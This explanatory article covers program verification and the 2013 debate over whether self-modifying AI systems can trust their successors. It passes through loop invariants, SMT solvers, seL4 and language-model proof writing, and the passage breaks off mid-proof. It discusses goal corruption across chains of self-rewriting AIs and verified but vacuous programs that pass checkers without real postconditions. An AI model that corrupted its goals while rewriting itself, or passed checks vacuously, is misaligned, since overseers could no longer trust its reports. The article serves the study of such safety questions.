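# Verifying a program's behaviour and reasoning about programs that create further programs

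## What is the difference between verifying a program and trusting the programs it will create?

Program verification means proving mathematically, usually with a machine's help, that a program meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do. The specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers might require that the output contain exactly the numbers in the input, and that no number in the output be smaller than the one before it. A proof covers every possible list because it is based on the program's text, whereas testers can run the program on ten thousand lists and still miss the one on which it fails.

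Some programs write other programs. If a program builds another to carry on its own task, the new program is its successor. A program can also change its own code, which computer scientists call self-modification, and the modified version is then its successor. Simple forms of self-modification already exist. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe coding agents that edit their own codebases, using search strategies that favour versions that score higher on programming benchmarks.

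Unlike the code of a sorting program, the code of a program's successors does not yet exist when the first program starts to run, so nobody can begin a proof from it. Any assurance about the successors has to come from the way the first program chooses what to build. In 2013 Benja Fallenstein and Jacob Steinhardt disagreed in public about whether ordinary verification methods could be extended to successors. Fallenstein was a mathematician who took part in workshops at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. Steinhardt was a graduate student at Stanford who had published work on verification.

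### Proof systems, soundness and consistency

A proof system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for building proofs. Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is an example. Each line of a formal proof must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of the rules, so a computer can check the proof without understanding what it is about.

A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Every sound system is consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true. But a consistent system can be unsound, because a system with a false axiom can prove falsehoods without ever contradicting itself.

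Anyone who acts on a proof assumes that the proof system is sound. For example, an engineer might ship a program because a checker accepted a proof that it never divides by zero. In ordinary verification, the engineer makes this assumption outside the proof, which is about division and contains no claim about the reliability of proofs.

When a program has to judge a successor that also acts on proofs, the program itself must rely on the assumption that the proof system is sound. Fallenstein described a toy model of this in an August 2013 interview, MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*. Suppose that a program takes an action only if it can prove that the action leads to a good outcome. It will not rewrite itself to pursue bad outcomes, because it will find no proof that such a rewrite turns out well. It seems that it should accept a rewrite that leaves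 its goals alone, since the new version will act only when it has proved that the outcome is good. But to conclude that the outcome will actually be good, the program must also prove that the new version's proof system, which is the same as its own, is sound. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, no consistent proof system of sufficient strength can prove its own soundness. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle.

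"Trust" has a narrow meaning in this literature. According to the *tiling agents* entry in the glossary of the discussion site LessWrong, an agent trusts later agents with the same axioms when it can formally prove that the conclusions those agents reach will be true.

### The exchange of 2013

The disagreement arose in the comments on Luke Muehlhauser's *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* (2013). Muehlhauser, who was then MIRI's executive director and had conducted the interview with Fallenstein, proposed that easy theoretical discoveries often go unmade for decades. One of his examples was a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about those probabilities. Researchers described it only in 2013, although it drew on ideas from the 1940s. He thought that MIRI's own research had produced many such discoveries.

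Steinhardt disagreed with the general thesis. In his experience, somebody had already explored almost every promising idea he came up with, and he had made progress mostly where a problem called for an unusual combination of tools. He attributed MIRI's interest in Löb's theorem to a failure to think concretely enough about the problem, and he gave two counterexamples. First, people predict their own future behaviour fairly well despite the theorem, and he had seen no argument why AI systems should be different. Second, researchers in program analysis, who build tools for reasoning about programs, routinely prove facts about programs even though the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can give the right answer for every program. If MIRI believed that such limits would constrain a human-level AI, he wrote, it should at least respond to the large literature suggesting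 otherwise.

The second counterexample annoyed Fallenstein because it answered an argument that MIRI had not made. She replied that nobody with more than a passing knowledge of undecidability thinks it rules out useful tools for useful classes of programs. A tool can report "unsure" and leave its user to try a simpler program. MIRI was concerned with one inference, from a successor acting only on proofs to its acting safely. If an agent cannot make that inference, having more programs to choose from does not help when every successor it wants to build will itself reason by proof.

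Steinhardt sketched a system that would accept changes to its code only if they came with a proof of safety. In reply, Fallenstein tried to explain why the two of them were misunderstanding each other. She suspected that Steinhardt was thinking of reasoning that follows the precise behaviour of the program under study. For example, if a loop lowers a variable by one on each pass and exits when the variable reaches zero, it is easy to see that the loop will end. MIRI wanted to be sure of a program that creates a program that creates a program, the last of which goes out into the world, learns about it and uses what it learns. She argued that this requires showing that the program you are writing will reason correctly about the program it is writing. She introduced the point with "I may be wrong about this" and was not confident that it would get the idea across.

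A proof about the loop mentions the variable, the subtraction and the exit condition, which all appear in the code. A proof about a chain of successors cannot mention the third program's variables, because the second program has not written it yet. Such a proof can use only the procedure by which each program selects the next and whatever we can show about that procedure's reliability. This difference does not depend on size or difficulty.

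In the same thread, one commenter asked whether program analysis could let an optimising program conclude that its own future decisions would tend to be good, without simulating them all. Steinhardt correctly pointed out that analysers accept any code as input, including their own, and that nothing special happens when they run on themselves. The commenter correctly replied that an analyser checks a property chosen beforehand by the people who wrote it, usually with a pattern of proof they also supplied, and does not assert its own soundness. An analyser that finds no memory errors in its own code has established something about that code's use of memory, but not that its own verdicts are true. A program would need to know that a successor's verdicts are true if it will rely on them.

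Paul Christiano, a co-author of the probabilistic result that Muehlhauser had praised, took a position between the two. He agreed with Steinhardt that MIRI had overstated the result's importance. But he thought Steinhardt had missed something, because nobody had a formal account of how reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality" works, even though people somehow manage it.

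Fallenstein and Steinhardt agreed on where they differed. Fallenstein asked whether Steinhardt expected that some form of reasoning closer to human thought than to formal logic, and so not subject to Löb's theorem, would be safe enough for a system that rewrites itself. He said yes, with some hedges, while she could imagine it but thought it unlikely. Steinhardt added that his deeper objection was to the abstractness of the case. He said that standard practice called for concrete examples, and that every example he could think of from his own and his colleagues' work in AI and verification counted against MIRI's conclusion. Fallenstein answered that she could supply fully specified toy models, but not a self-rewriting general intelligence that runs into the obstacle, because nobody knew how to write down a general intelligence of any kind. Both remarks were fair. The obstacle is a theorem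 about the toy models, and in 2013 its relevance to real systems depended on a guess about how such systems would reason.

### The argument from long chains

Fallenstein thought the obstacle would matter mainly because of an argument she credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. In this argument, AI 1 builds AI 2, which builds AI 3, and so on up to AI 1,000,000.

The people who build AI 1 want every system in the series to be safe. They cannot verify AI 1,000,000 by examining it, because AI 999,999, which is far more capable than they are, designed it on principles they do not understand. They can, however, reason from its origin. AI 1,000,000 is safe because AI 999,999 builds only safe systems. AI 999,999 builds only safe systems because AI 999,998 builds only systems with that property, and so on back to AI 1, the only system whose code the builders can examine. This argument has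 the form of a mathematical induction. The builders show that AI 1 meets a certain standard, and that any system that meets the standard will build only systems that also meet it. Every system in the series therefore meets the standard, however long the series runs and whatever the later designs look like.

The second half of the argument puts AI 1 in the human builders' place. When AI 1 considers whether to build AI 2, it faces much the same problem as they did, because AI 2 will build systems that AI 1 cannot examine and might not be able to understand. AI 1 can therefore approve AI 2 only on the general grounds that AI 2 will build only what it has shown to be safe, and that whatever it has shown to be safe is safe. If AI 1 cannot reason this way, it must either not build AI 2 or build it on weaker grounds. And if AI 1 reasons by formal proof and AI 2 uses the same proof system, AI 1 cannot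 prove that whatever AI 2 has shown to be safe is safe.

Fallenstein used this to challenge Steinhardt's own proposal. Steinhardt regarded a system as safe if it accepted only modifications that came with a proof of safety, presumably because he believed that a modification with such a proof would in fact be safe. Fallenstein accepted that inference but argued that Steinhardt was making it himself, from outside the system, while seeing no need for the system to be able to make it. Steinhardt was not convinced that he would reason this way, and he put off the technical points until he could talk to Christiano in person.

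A longer chain also requires more certainty at each step. In the interview, Fallenstein spoke of billions of rewrites. If a system rewrites itself a billion times, and each rewrite has at most a one in 100 billion chance of corrupting its goals, the total risk is at most one in a hundred. A risk of one in a million per rewrite would be excellent by most engineering standards, but it would produce about a thousand corruptions on average over a billion rewrites.

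Muehlhauser raised Steinhardt's answer to this arithmetic in the interview with Fallenstein. Adding up the risks gives the true total only if the failures never coincide. If the histories in which one step goes wrong are largely those in which other steps also go wrong, the overall chance of any failure can be much smaller than the sum. Steinhardt said that he would first try using a martingale, a random process whose expected next value always equals its present value. In a closely related result, if a quantity can never be negative and its expected value never rises from one step to the next, the chance that it ever reaches a hundred times its starting value is at most one in a hundred, however many steps follow. A designer who could find such a quantity that tracked the danger of goal corruption would have a bound for an unlimited future, even with some randomness at every step.

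Fallenstein accepted the mathematics but thought it changed little. Martingales allow somewhat larger risks in certain circumstances, but most steps would still require extreme confidence, and she did not see how experiments could supply it. They would have to show how an early rewrite will turn out once the system is vastly more capable and has resources that nobody yet has for a simulation. She considered machine-checked formal proof the only known way to become that sure of an abstract conclusion. Steinhardt's tool also requires someone to show that the chosen quantity does not rise on average when the system replaces its own design, which is again a claim about successors whose code nobody has seen.

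She applied the same standard to people. In the thread, she imagined a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain that tries to make itself superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes while keeping its values. She expected it either to fail, by ending up with very different values or ceasing to work, or to notice how much confidence each change required and refrain from making most of them. The only way she knew to reach that confidence was through formally verified proofs. The thought experiment directly addresses Steinhardt's first counterexample, because people who predict their own behaviour well have never had to do so across a redesign of their own brains. Her prediction is still an intuition about an experiment that nobody can run, and she said that a convincing case against it would move her towards his view.

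The long-chain argument makes two claims, and the first is more secure. The first, that the builders must reason from origins, follows almost directly from the set-up, because they cannot read designs that do not exist. The second, that AI 1 must do so by formal proof, depends on how much confidence one demands. Fallenstein expected a realistic system to use probabilistic reasoning about most things, and did not expect it to prove that its actions lead to good outcomes. For one of its own parts, such as an image-processing routine, she thought the system might prove only that the routine always finishes within a certain number of steps. It could otherwise rely on the routine's good record, because it can recover from a mistake in reading an image. She did not think a good record would be enough for the code that checks whether future rewrites keep the same goals.

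### The Vingean principle

The long-chain argument assumes that a builder cannot predict in detail what a more capable successor will do. MIRI's researchers call this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer whose editor told him that no one could write a story about a human of amplified intelligence. Under this principle, an agent must therefore judge a smarter successor in general terms.

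The standard illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with much material on AI alignment, explains why the programmers could not have predicted Deep Blue's every move. Anyone who could do so could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves, and the programmers could not play at that level. But they knew how the program searched through the possible continuations of a game and chose among them, so they had good grounds to expect it to play to win and could predict the result of its moves better than the moves themselves.

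Someone can know more about the outcome of a chess game than about the moves that lead to it. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose that at each turn a player writes down a probability for every move that Deep Blue might make, and that RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. On any single turn the player has the same expectations of both programs, but over a whole game Deep Blue will probably win and RandomBlue will probably lose. If Deep Blue makes a move that the player thought unlikely, the player should conclude that the move is good and that the game will go worse than expected. After an equally unlikely move by RandomBlue, the player can expect to win sooner. The player therefore knows something about how Deep Blue chooses its moves that a list of probabilities for its next move doesn't include.

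The principle does not hold in a game as simple as noughts and crosses, where the best play is common knowledge and no player, however clever, can surprise an informed opponent with a better move. It also does not imply that people can know nothing about minds more capable than their own, a conclusion that Arbital expressly rejects.

A naive way to evaluate a plan that involves another agent is to work out what that agent would do in each situation and then score the results. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that an agent that could do this for its successor would already know all the successor's actions, so the successor would not be smarter in any way. A theory of agents that create smarter successors therefore has to use statements that don't name particular actions, of the form "for every action that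 the successor might take, if the successor has proved the action safe, then ...".

Ordinary verification also uses general statements. The proof about the sorting program covers countless lists that nobody has ever sorted, and nobody has to work out the output for each one. The two tasks differ in whether the person giving the proof has the code, not in whether they know particular outputs. In this respect, Deep Blue is closer to ordinary verification than its role as an illustration suggests. Its programmers had written the search procedure and knew exactly what counts as a win, and the program did not design another chess player. The example shows that one can have well-founded confidence in a program whose actions one cannot foresee, but it does not show that this confidence remains well founded when one program creates the next.

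Soares and Fallenstein compared verifying a "smart" drone with verifying an artificial general in command of a whole war. Existing techniques could ensure that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, they wrote, but the general would be a different problem because it has far more autonomy, more ways to find unexpected strategies and more influence over the future. They called the study of how agents can reason about smarter agents Vingean reflection. They chose formal logic as a place to start, partly because people already use formal methods when they want very high reliability, as in autopilot software. In the abstract that MIRI published with its *New report* on the subject in January 2015, Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but they considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

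### Why MIRI left program verification aside

Soares and Fallenstein also explain in their agenda why MIRI was not working on verification itself. They described verification techniques as "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs, but left the subject out primarily because an active community of researchers was already studying it and they wanted to limit the agenda to uncrowded fields. They also required that a problem allow immediate progress, bear on aligned systems in particular rather than intelligent systems in general, and be one that people could not safely delegate to the machines themselves.

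This partly answers Steinhardt's complaint that MIRI had ignored a large literature. The agenda treats verification as necessary work for others to do, and it does not claim that the methods fail. But Steinhardt also wanted an explanation of why the existing tools, or tools developed from them, would be insufficient for systems that rewrite themselves. On that question, the agenda offers the comparison between the drone and the general, which illustrates the difference vividly but does not show where a particular verification method breaks down.

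## How does automated verification prove what a program does?

Fallenstein's example of ordinary verification was a loop that lowers a variable until it reaches zero. With one more variable, the same loop can illustrate most of the methods that verifiers use:

```
n := 4
s := 0
while n ≠ 0:
    s := s + n
    n := n − 1
```

Each pass adds n to s and then lowers n by one. The loop ends when n is 0, and by then s is 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10. Running the program would confirm this only when n starts at 4, while a proof can also cover starting values nobody has tried.

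### Hoare triples and loop invariants

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced a notation for claims about programs. A Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, means that if P is true before the code C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. For the loop, the triple is {n = 4 and s = 0} loop {s = 10}.

Hoare's rules reduce claims about what a program does to claims about numbers. For example, to prove that n is at least 0 after the assignment `n := n − 1`, one replaces n with n − 1 in the condition and checks that n − 1 is at least 0 before the assignment. Two assignments in a row require two replacements. This method doesn't work directly for loops, because the number of passes, and so the number of replacements, can depend on the input.

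The solution is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. A suitable invariant here is s + n(n+1)/2 = 10. The expression n(n+1)/2 is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n, which is what the loop has yet to add. So the invariant means that s, the amount already added, and the amount still to be added total 10.

| Passes completed | n | s | n(n+1)/2 | Total |
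|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The table only records one run. To prove the triple, a verifier has to establish three conditions, which Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, call establishment, preservation and post-condition:

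1. The invariant is true at the start. With n = 4 and s = 0, the total is 0 + 4 × 5/2 = 10.
2. If the invariant is true before a pass, it is true after it. The pass changes s to s + n and n to n − 1, so the new total is (s + n) + (n − 1)n/2. This simplifies to s + n(n+1)/2, the old total.
3. When the loop ends, the invariant implies the postcondition. At that point n is 0, so the invariant becomes s = 10.

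The second condition covers every pass at once, so the proof does not grow with the number of passes. If n starts at an unknown whole number N ≥ 0, the same argument shows that s ends at N(N+1)/2.

### Ranking functions

A Hoare triple guarantees its postcondition only if the loop finishes. If n starts at −1, the loop lowers it to −2, −3 and so on, so n never reaches 0. The total s + n(n+1)/2 is 0 at the start and stays at 0 on every pass, so all three conditions hold for the postcondition s = 0, and the triple is true even though the program never produces the answer.

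To prove that a loop ends, verifiers use a ranking function, a quantity that falls with every pass and cannot fall for ever. Here the ranking function is n, which falls by one on each pass. That is not enough, because n would fall for ever if it started at −1. The proof also needs a second invariant, that n is a whole number no smaller than 0. This is true at the start, where n is 4, and stays true because the body runs only when n is not 0, so n is at least 1 before the subtraction and at least 0 after it. A proof of the triple alone establishes partial correctness, and a proof that also includes termination establishes total correctness.

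Programmers who use verification tools write ranking functions into their code. In a sample task from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, a function turns a list of binary digits into a number by calling itself on the rest of the list. The clause "decreases v.len()" marks the list's length as the quantity that falls with each call.

### From an annotated program to an SMT solver

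In languages such as Dafny and Verus, programmers write the precondition, postcondition, invariants and ranking functions next to the code. Frama-C lets them do the same for C programs. The tool applies rules like Hoare's to the annotated program and produces logical formulas called verification conditions. If all of these formulas are true for all values of the variables, the program meets its specification.

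The tool then passes the formulas to an SMT solver. The letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories", and such a solver looks for values that make a formula true, where the formula may combine logic with arithmetic and other branches of mathematics. The tool wants to know whether a condition is *always* true, so it gives the solver the negation. To check preservation in the example, it asks for whole numbers n and s that satisfy all of the following:

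- n ≥ 0 and n ≠ 0
- s + n(n+1)/2 = 10
- (s + n) + (n − 1)n/2 ≠ 10

The last two lines contradict each other, so the solver reports that no such numbers exist. This proves preservation for every n and s.

A check can fail even when the program is correct. Suppose the programmer had used the simpler invariant s ≤ 10. It is true throughout the run, but the solver can return s = 10 and n = 1 as a counterexample, because one more pass from there would raise s to 11. The real program never reaches that combination, because s is 9 when n is 1. Knowing only that s ≤ 10 before a pass is not enough to prove that s ≤ 10 after it, so the programmer has to strengthen the invariant. Much of the skill in verification is finding invariants that are strong enough.

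Solvers can also run out of time, particularly when a formula multiplies variables. The alternative is a proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), in which a person or another program writes the proof and a small program called the kernel checks each step. Yao's MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), traces this design to systems built at Stanford and Edinburgh. The choice between a solver and a proof assistant affects the trusted base, meaning the parts of a system that the verifier assumes are correct without proof. A Dafny user trusts the solver and the translation into formulas, while a Lean user trusts mainly the kernel.

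Both also depend on the proof using the same kind of number as the program. In his slides *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (2026), Vojdani proves in Dafny that a method for absolute values never returns a negative result, and compares it with a Java version on a thousand inputs. They disagree once, at −2,147,483,648. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, but a 32-bit Java integer cannot hold +2,147,483,648, so the Java code returns the negative number unchanged. With 32-bit integers, the summing loop also gives the wrong answer once n reaches 65,536, because the sum no longer fits. The proof above is valid for whole numbers of any size, but a proof for 32-bit integers would need an upper limit on n in the precondition.

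### Model checking and abstract interpretation

A model checker explores every state that the program can reach, so it does not have to search for an invariant. In the example, a state is a pair of values for n and s at the top of the loop, and there are five, one for each row of the table. The checker finds that s is 10 in the only state where n is 0. No state leads back to an earlier one, so the loop must end.

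The difficulty is the number of states. If n may start anywhere between 0 and a million, the loop has about 500 billion states, and if n has no upper limit, it has infinitely many. Model checkers can handle more states by describing large sets of them compactly, but this isn't always enough. Bounded model checking examines only runs up to a chosen length. For example, the tool might write out ten passes of the loop as one formula and use an SMT solver to search for a run that violates the specification. This covers every starting value from 0 to 10, but not 11.

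Abstract interpretation covers all of a program's runs, even if there are infinitely many, by describing them approximately. The simplest version replaces each variable's exact value with an interval. At the top of the loop, the analyser starts with n = 4 and s = 0. After one pass, n is 3 and s is 4, so it extends the intervals to cover both visits, with n between 3 and 4 and s between 0 and 4. In the next pass, computed from these intervals, the largest possible sum is 4 + 4, so s lies between 0 and 8. The following passes raise the upper limit to 12 and then 16.

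After four passes, the interval for n has settled at 0 to 4, because the body never runs when n is 0. But the upper limit for s would keep rising by 4 forever, because the intervals don't rule out adding 4 on every pass. Analysers therefore use widening, a step that replaces an ever-growing limit with infinity. The result is that n stays between 0 and 4 and s is never negative.

This description is an over-approximation, a simplified model that allows everything the real program can do and possibly more. For example, it allows n = 4 together with s = 16, which never happens in the program. Because the model includes everything the program can do, whatever is impossible in the model is also impossible in the program. The analyser has therefore proved that s is never negative. It has not proved that s ends at 10, so it would have to report a possible violation of that postcondition, which would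 be a false alarm. An analyser that tracked the relation between n and s expressed in the invariant could avoid this false alarm, but it would need more computation.

Over-approximation works only if each step of the analysis is sound. Vojdani gives the condition as f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f♯(a)). Here a is a description such as "between 3 and 4", γ(a) is the set of values it stands for, f is the real operation and f♯ is the analyser's version of it. Applying the real operation to any of those values must give a result that the analyser's result covers. If n is 3 or 4, subtracting one gives 2 or 3, so "between 2 and 3" is a sound answer and "exactly 3" is not.

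Intervals are often enough to prove modest but useful claims. In another of Vojdani's examples, x starts between −10 and 10, and the program doubles it if it is above 5 and otherwise replaces it with 9 − x. The analyser calculates that x must end up between 4 and 20, so a later division by x cannot divide by zero.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every program and input whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a program H could do it. Then someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. D runs for ever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, either answer from H is wrong, so H cannot exist.

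In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result to nearly every question about a program's behaviour. He proved that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no method can decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, no method can decide for every program whether it computes the sum from 1 to n. From any program P, we can build a new one that runs P, throws away the result and then runs a loop that computes the sum. The new program computes the sum if and only if P stops, so a method that could recognise summing programs would also solve the halting problem.

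As Fallenstein and Steinhardt agreed, neither theorem rules out a proof about a particular program, or a method that sometimes answers "unknown". An abstract interpreter always finishes and never overlooks an error of the kind it checks for, but as a result it sometimes reports errors that don't exist.

Programmers can also write programs that are easy to verify. The summing loop has an obvious ranking function. Another loop, about as short, halves n when n is even, replaces it with 3n + 1 when n is odd, and stops when n reaches 1. Every starting value tried so far reaches 1, but mathematicians have not proved that all of them do. A programmer who needs a guarantee that a program will stop can avoid such loops, or add a counter that stops them after a fixed number of passes.

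The theorems rule out a general method that finds a proof whenever one exists and reports correctly when none does, but a simple program can still check any finished proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a verification researcher, describes the history of proof assistants as work within this limit. The checker can verify a proof from any source, including a mathematician, an exhaustive search or an unreliable language model.

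### The seL4 kernel

The best-known result of these methods is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart, so an error in it can undermine everything that runs on top. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) reports that an earlier verified kernel, Kit, had only about 300 lines of machine language, while seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. In 2009, seL4's developers used Isabelle/HOL to prove that the C code meets a formal specification of what the kernel should do. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes seL4 as the first general-purpose kernel with a full proof of this kind.

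The proof took some 200,000 lines of Isabelle script, more than twenty for each line of C in the program. *Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015), which reviews other verification projects, gives the effort as around 11 person-years, and the 2026 survey gives about 22. The larger totals include general tools and libraries as well as the proof of seL4 itself. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper on an operating system built on seL4, puts the cost at about $350 per line of code, or roughly $3 million in total.

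The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware worked correctly. By 2014 the developers had extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, so it no longer assumed that the compiler was correct. They had also proved that the kernel enforces its rules about what each program may access, and that information cannot leak between programs it is supposed to keep apart. These results do not cover the whole operating system. seL4 is a microkernel, which leaves as much as possible to separate programs, and complex parts such as memory management lie outside the kernel and therefore the proof, according to the 2026 survey.

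*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* also reports from the project that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Doubling the specification's length makes the proof take about four times as much work. Ten separate modules, each with a tenth of the specification, would take about a tenth of the effort of one large system, provided that the boundaries between them hold. The paper proposes using seL4 to enforce those boundaries. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, describes more ambitious kernels that other teams have since verified, including one that runs several tasks at once on ordinary x86 processors.

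### Language models that propose invariants and proofs

Human labour was the main cost of seL4, and language models can now do some of it. They often make mistakes, but these matter less here than in most uses because the checker rejects wrong proofs. Researchers call this "guess and check".

Li and colleagues built a tool called LORIS that applies it to loop invariants. A language model reads a C program and suggests invariants, and Frama-C checks the three conditions. If a check fails, LORIS has the model write out its reasoning for the invariant step by step in English. A second session of the model translates each step into a logical implication, and an SMT solver finds the ones that are false. LORIS then tells the model which step was wrong.

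One example is a loop that runs m times and raises or lowers a variable by one on each pass. The model correctly related the variable to the loop counter j but did not state that j never exceeds m + 1. In its written argument, it assumed that j equals m + 1 at the end, but the loop's exit condition implied only that j is greater than m. After receiving this error, the model added the missing limit and the proof succeeded.

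With the GPT-4.1 model, LORIS solved 445 of 460 programs at least once in five attempts, and 93.1% of all attempts succeeded. Two earlier tools using the same model solved 414 and 409. The model solved 140 of the 445 programs only with feedback on its reasoning. Each program was small, with one loop and one function. Some of the unsolved programs required reasoning about the whole program. In one, a branch that would have made a variable negative could never run, but the model failed to detect this and kept trying to repair an invariant for negative values.

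Bursuc and colleagues tested whether models could write both the code and its proof from a formal specification, a task they call *vericoding*. Their benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. A model usually had five attempts at each task and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. Nine models together solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. The best single model in each language solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively. On an older test, in which models add missing annotations to Dafny programs, the best score had risen from 68% in June 2024 to 89%.

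The Lean figure dates from September 2025 and is out of date. In May 2026, Yao reran 423 of the Lean tasks, chosen for the quality of their specifications. In a set-up close to the original, with extended reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of them, little more than GPT-5's 22.5%. Yao then let GPT-5.4 reason at length, see its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematical library. It solved 60.3% with ten model calls per task and 95.0% with fifty. The low scores of 2025 were therefore due at least as much to how researchers ran the models as to what the models could do.

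*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports a larger single result, a proof that one step of a compiler is correct. An AI coding agent wrote the proof, which is about 7,800 lines long, in roughly four days in February 2026. It followed the technique of a comparable proof that had taken the paper's author several months. The author chose the order of the work and explained the underlying idea in words when the agent got stuck, but wrote none of the proof.

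Whole software projects are harder to verify. For *Vero* (2026), Ye, Lou and colleagues converted 43 real projects into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total, and asked agents to write the code and prove everything within 90 minutes. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. The next best completed eight. There were ten projects that no agent completed, whether or not it was given working code to start from.

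The two GPT-5.5 figures differ so much because the unproved specifications tend to depend on one another. A group of them often needs the same few invariants, so an agent that doesn't find those fails on the whole group. Successful agents built shared collections of lemmas, or intermediate results, and used them in many proofs. This resembles how human teams handle large verifications, and it fits the seL4 finding that effort grows faster than size. The results also come from agents limited to an hour and a half, and the weaker ones were still writing proofs when their time ran out.

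### Proofs of the wrong statement

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the risk lies in the specification. Vojdani uses sorting as an example. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, and not that it contain the input's items, Dafny accepts the proof for a method that always returns an empty list.

Experts make similar mistakes. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark in which models write a formal specification from an English description, then the code, then the proofs. They judged that 80 of its 161 reference specifications were probably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. Under the benchmark's original rules, agents completed up to 59 tasks, compared with one in the original study. Faulty specifications had become a bigger obstacle than difficult proofs, since the best agent wrote code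 and proved that it met the specification in 92.3% of cases where the reference specification was sound.

A program can also pass the checker when there is almost nothing to prove. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published system in which a model writes Dafny code that the system then translates into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of its programs on a standard set of exercises, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those, Dafny had checked properties such as termination, but not whether the answers were right. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification, though this measure is strict because a good postcondition can stand on its own.

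In the paper's system, every proof refers to such a specification. Even so, between 11% and 15% of the verified Rust programs failed hidden tests. If the tests and tools were correct, the specifications for most of the failed programs must have missed something the user wanted. Checkers cannot detect this because they compare the program only with its specification.

### The code comes before the proof

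All these methods start from the text of a program. Hoare's rules replace variables with expressions taken from the program's assignments. Model checkers compute each new state by executing the program's statements, and abstract interpreters need a sound rule for each of its operations. A language model that writes both code and proof still has to write the code before the checker can accept anything. In Vero, for example, each specification is a statement about any possible implementation, so it can exist before the code does, but the theorem that an agent must prove names one particular implementation. The agents settled most of their code in the first half of the session and kept writing proofs until the end.

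Suppose the body of the summing loop, instead of `s := s + n`, ran whatever program the previous pass had written. To prove preservation, a verifier would need to know what that program does to s, but would have no expression to substitute for s. The verifier could still prove something if the surrounding code limited what any program could do. The seL4 proofs of access control work this way. They apply to programs that nobody has written yet, because the kernel blocks forbidden access whatever the program does. But they are proofs about the kernel, whose code the verifiers could examine, and they don't show whether a program will make good use of the access it is allowed.

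## How are compilers and other programs that write programs verified?

A compiler produces a new program by translating one from a language that people write, such as C, into instructions that a processor can run. Its developers cannot know which programs others will give it, but researchers have proved that certain compilers translate every program correctly. These proofs cover code that nobody has written yet, as any proof about a program's successors would also have to.

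### A compiler for arithmetic

Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, dates the first such proof to 1967. It concerned a compiler for arithmetic expressions, and a computer checked a version of it in 1972. The target was a stack machine, which keeps its numbers in a pile and works only on those at the top. A small example needs three instructions. `push n` puts the number n on top of the stack, `add` replaces the top two numbers with their sum, and `mul` replaces them with their product. The whole compiler is three lines long:

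```
compile(n)     = push n
compile(a + b) = compile(a), compile(b), add
compile(a × b) = compile(a), compile(b), mul
```

For (2 + 3) × 4 it produces five instructions:

| Instruction | Stack afterwards, top first |
|---|---|
| push 2 | 2 |
| push 3 | 3, 2 |
| add | 5 |
| push 4 | 4, 5 |
| mul | 20 |

The claim to prove is that, for every expression e and every stack S, running compile(e) puts the value of e on top of S and leaves the rest of S unchanged. The more natural claim, that the compiled code leaves the value of the expression when started on an empty stack, is true but too weak for the proof. It does not cover the code for 4 in the example, which starts when 5 is already on the stack. The loop invariant s ≤ 10 was also true but too weak, and it too had to be replaced with a stronger claim.

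The proof is by induction on the expression, which means proving the claim for the simplest expressions, and then proving it for larger ones by assuming it holds for their parts.

1. If e is a number n, the code is `push n`, which puts n on top of S.
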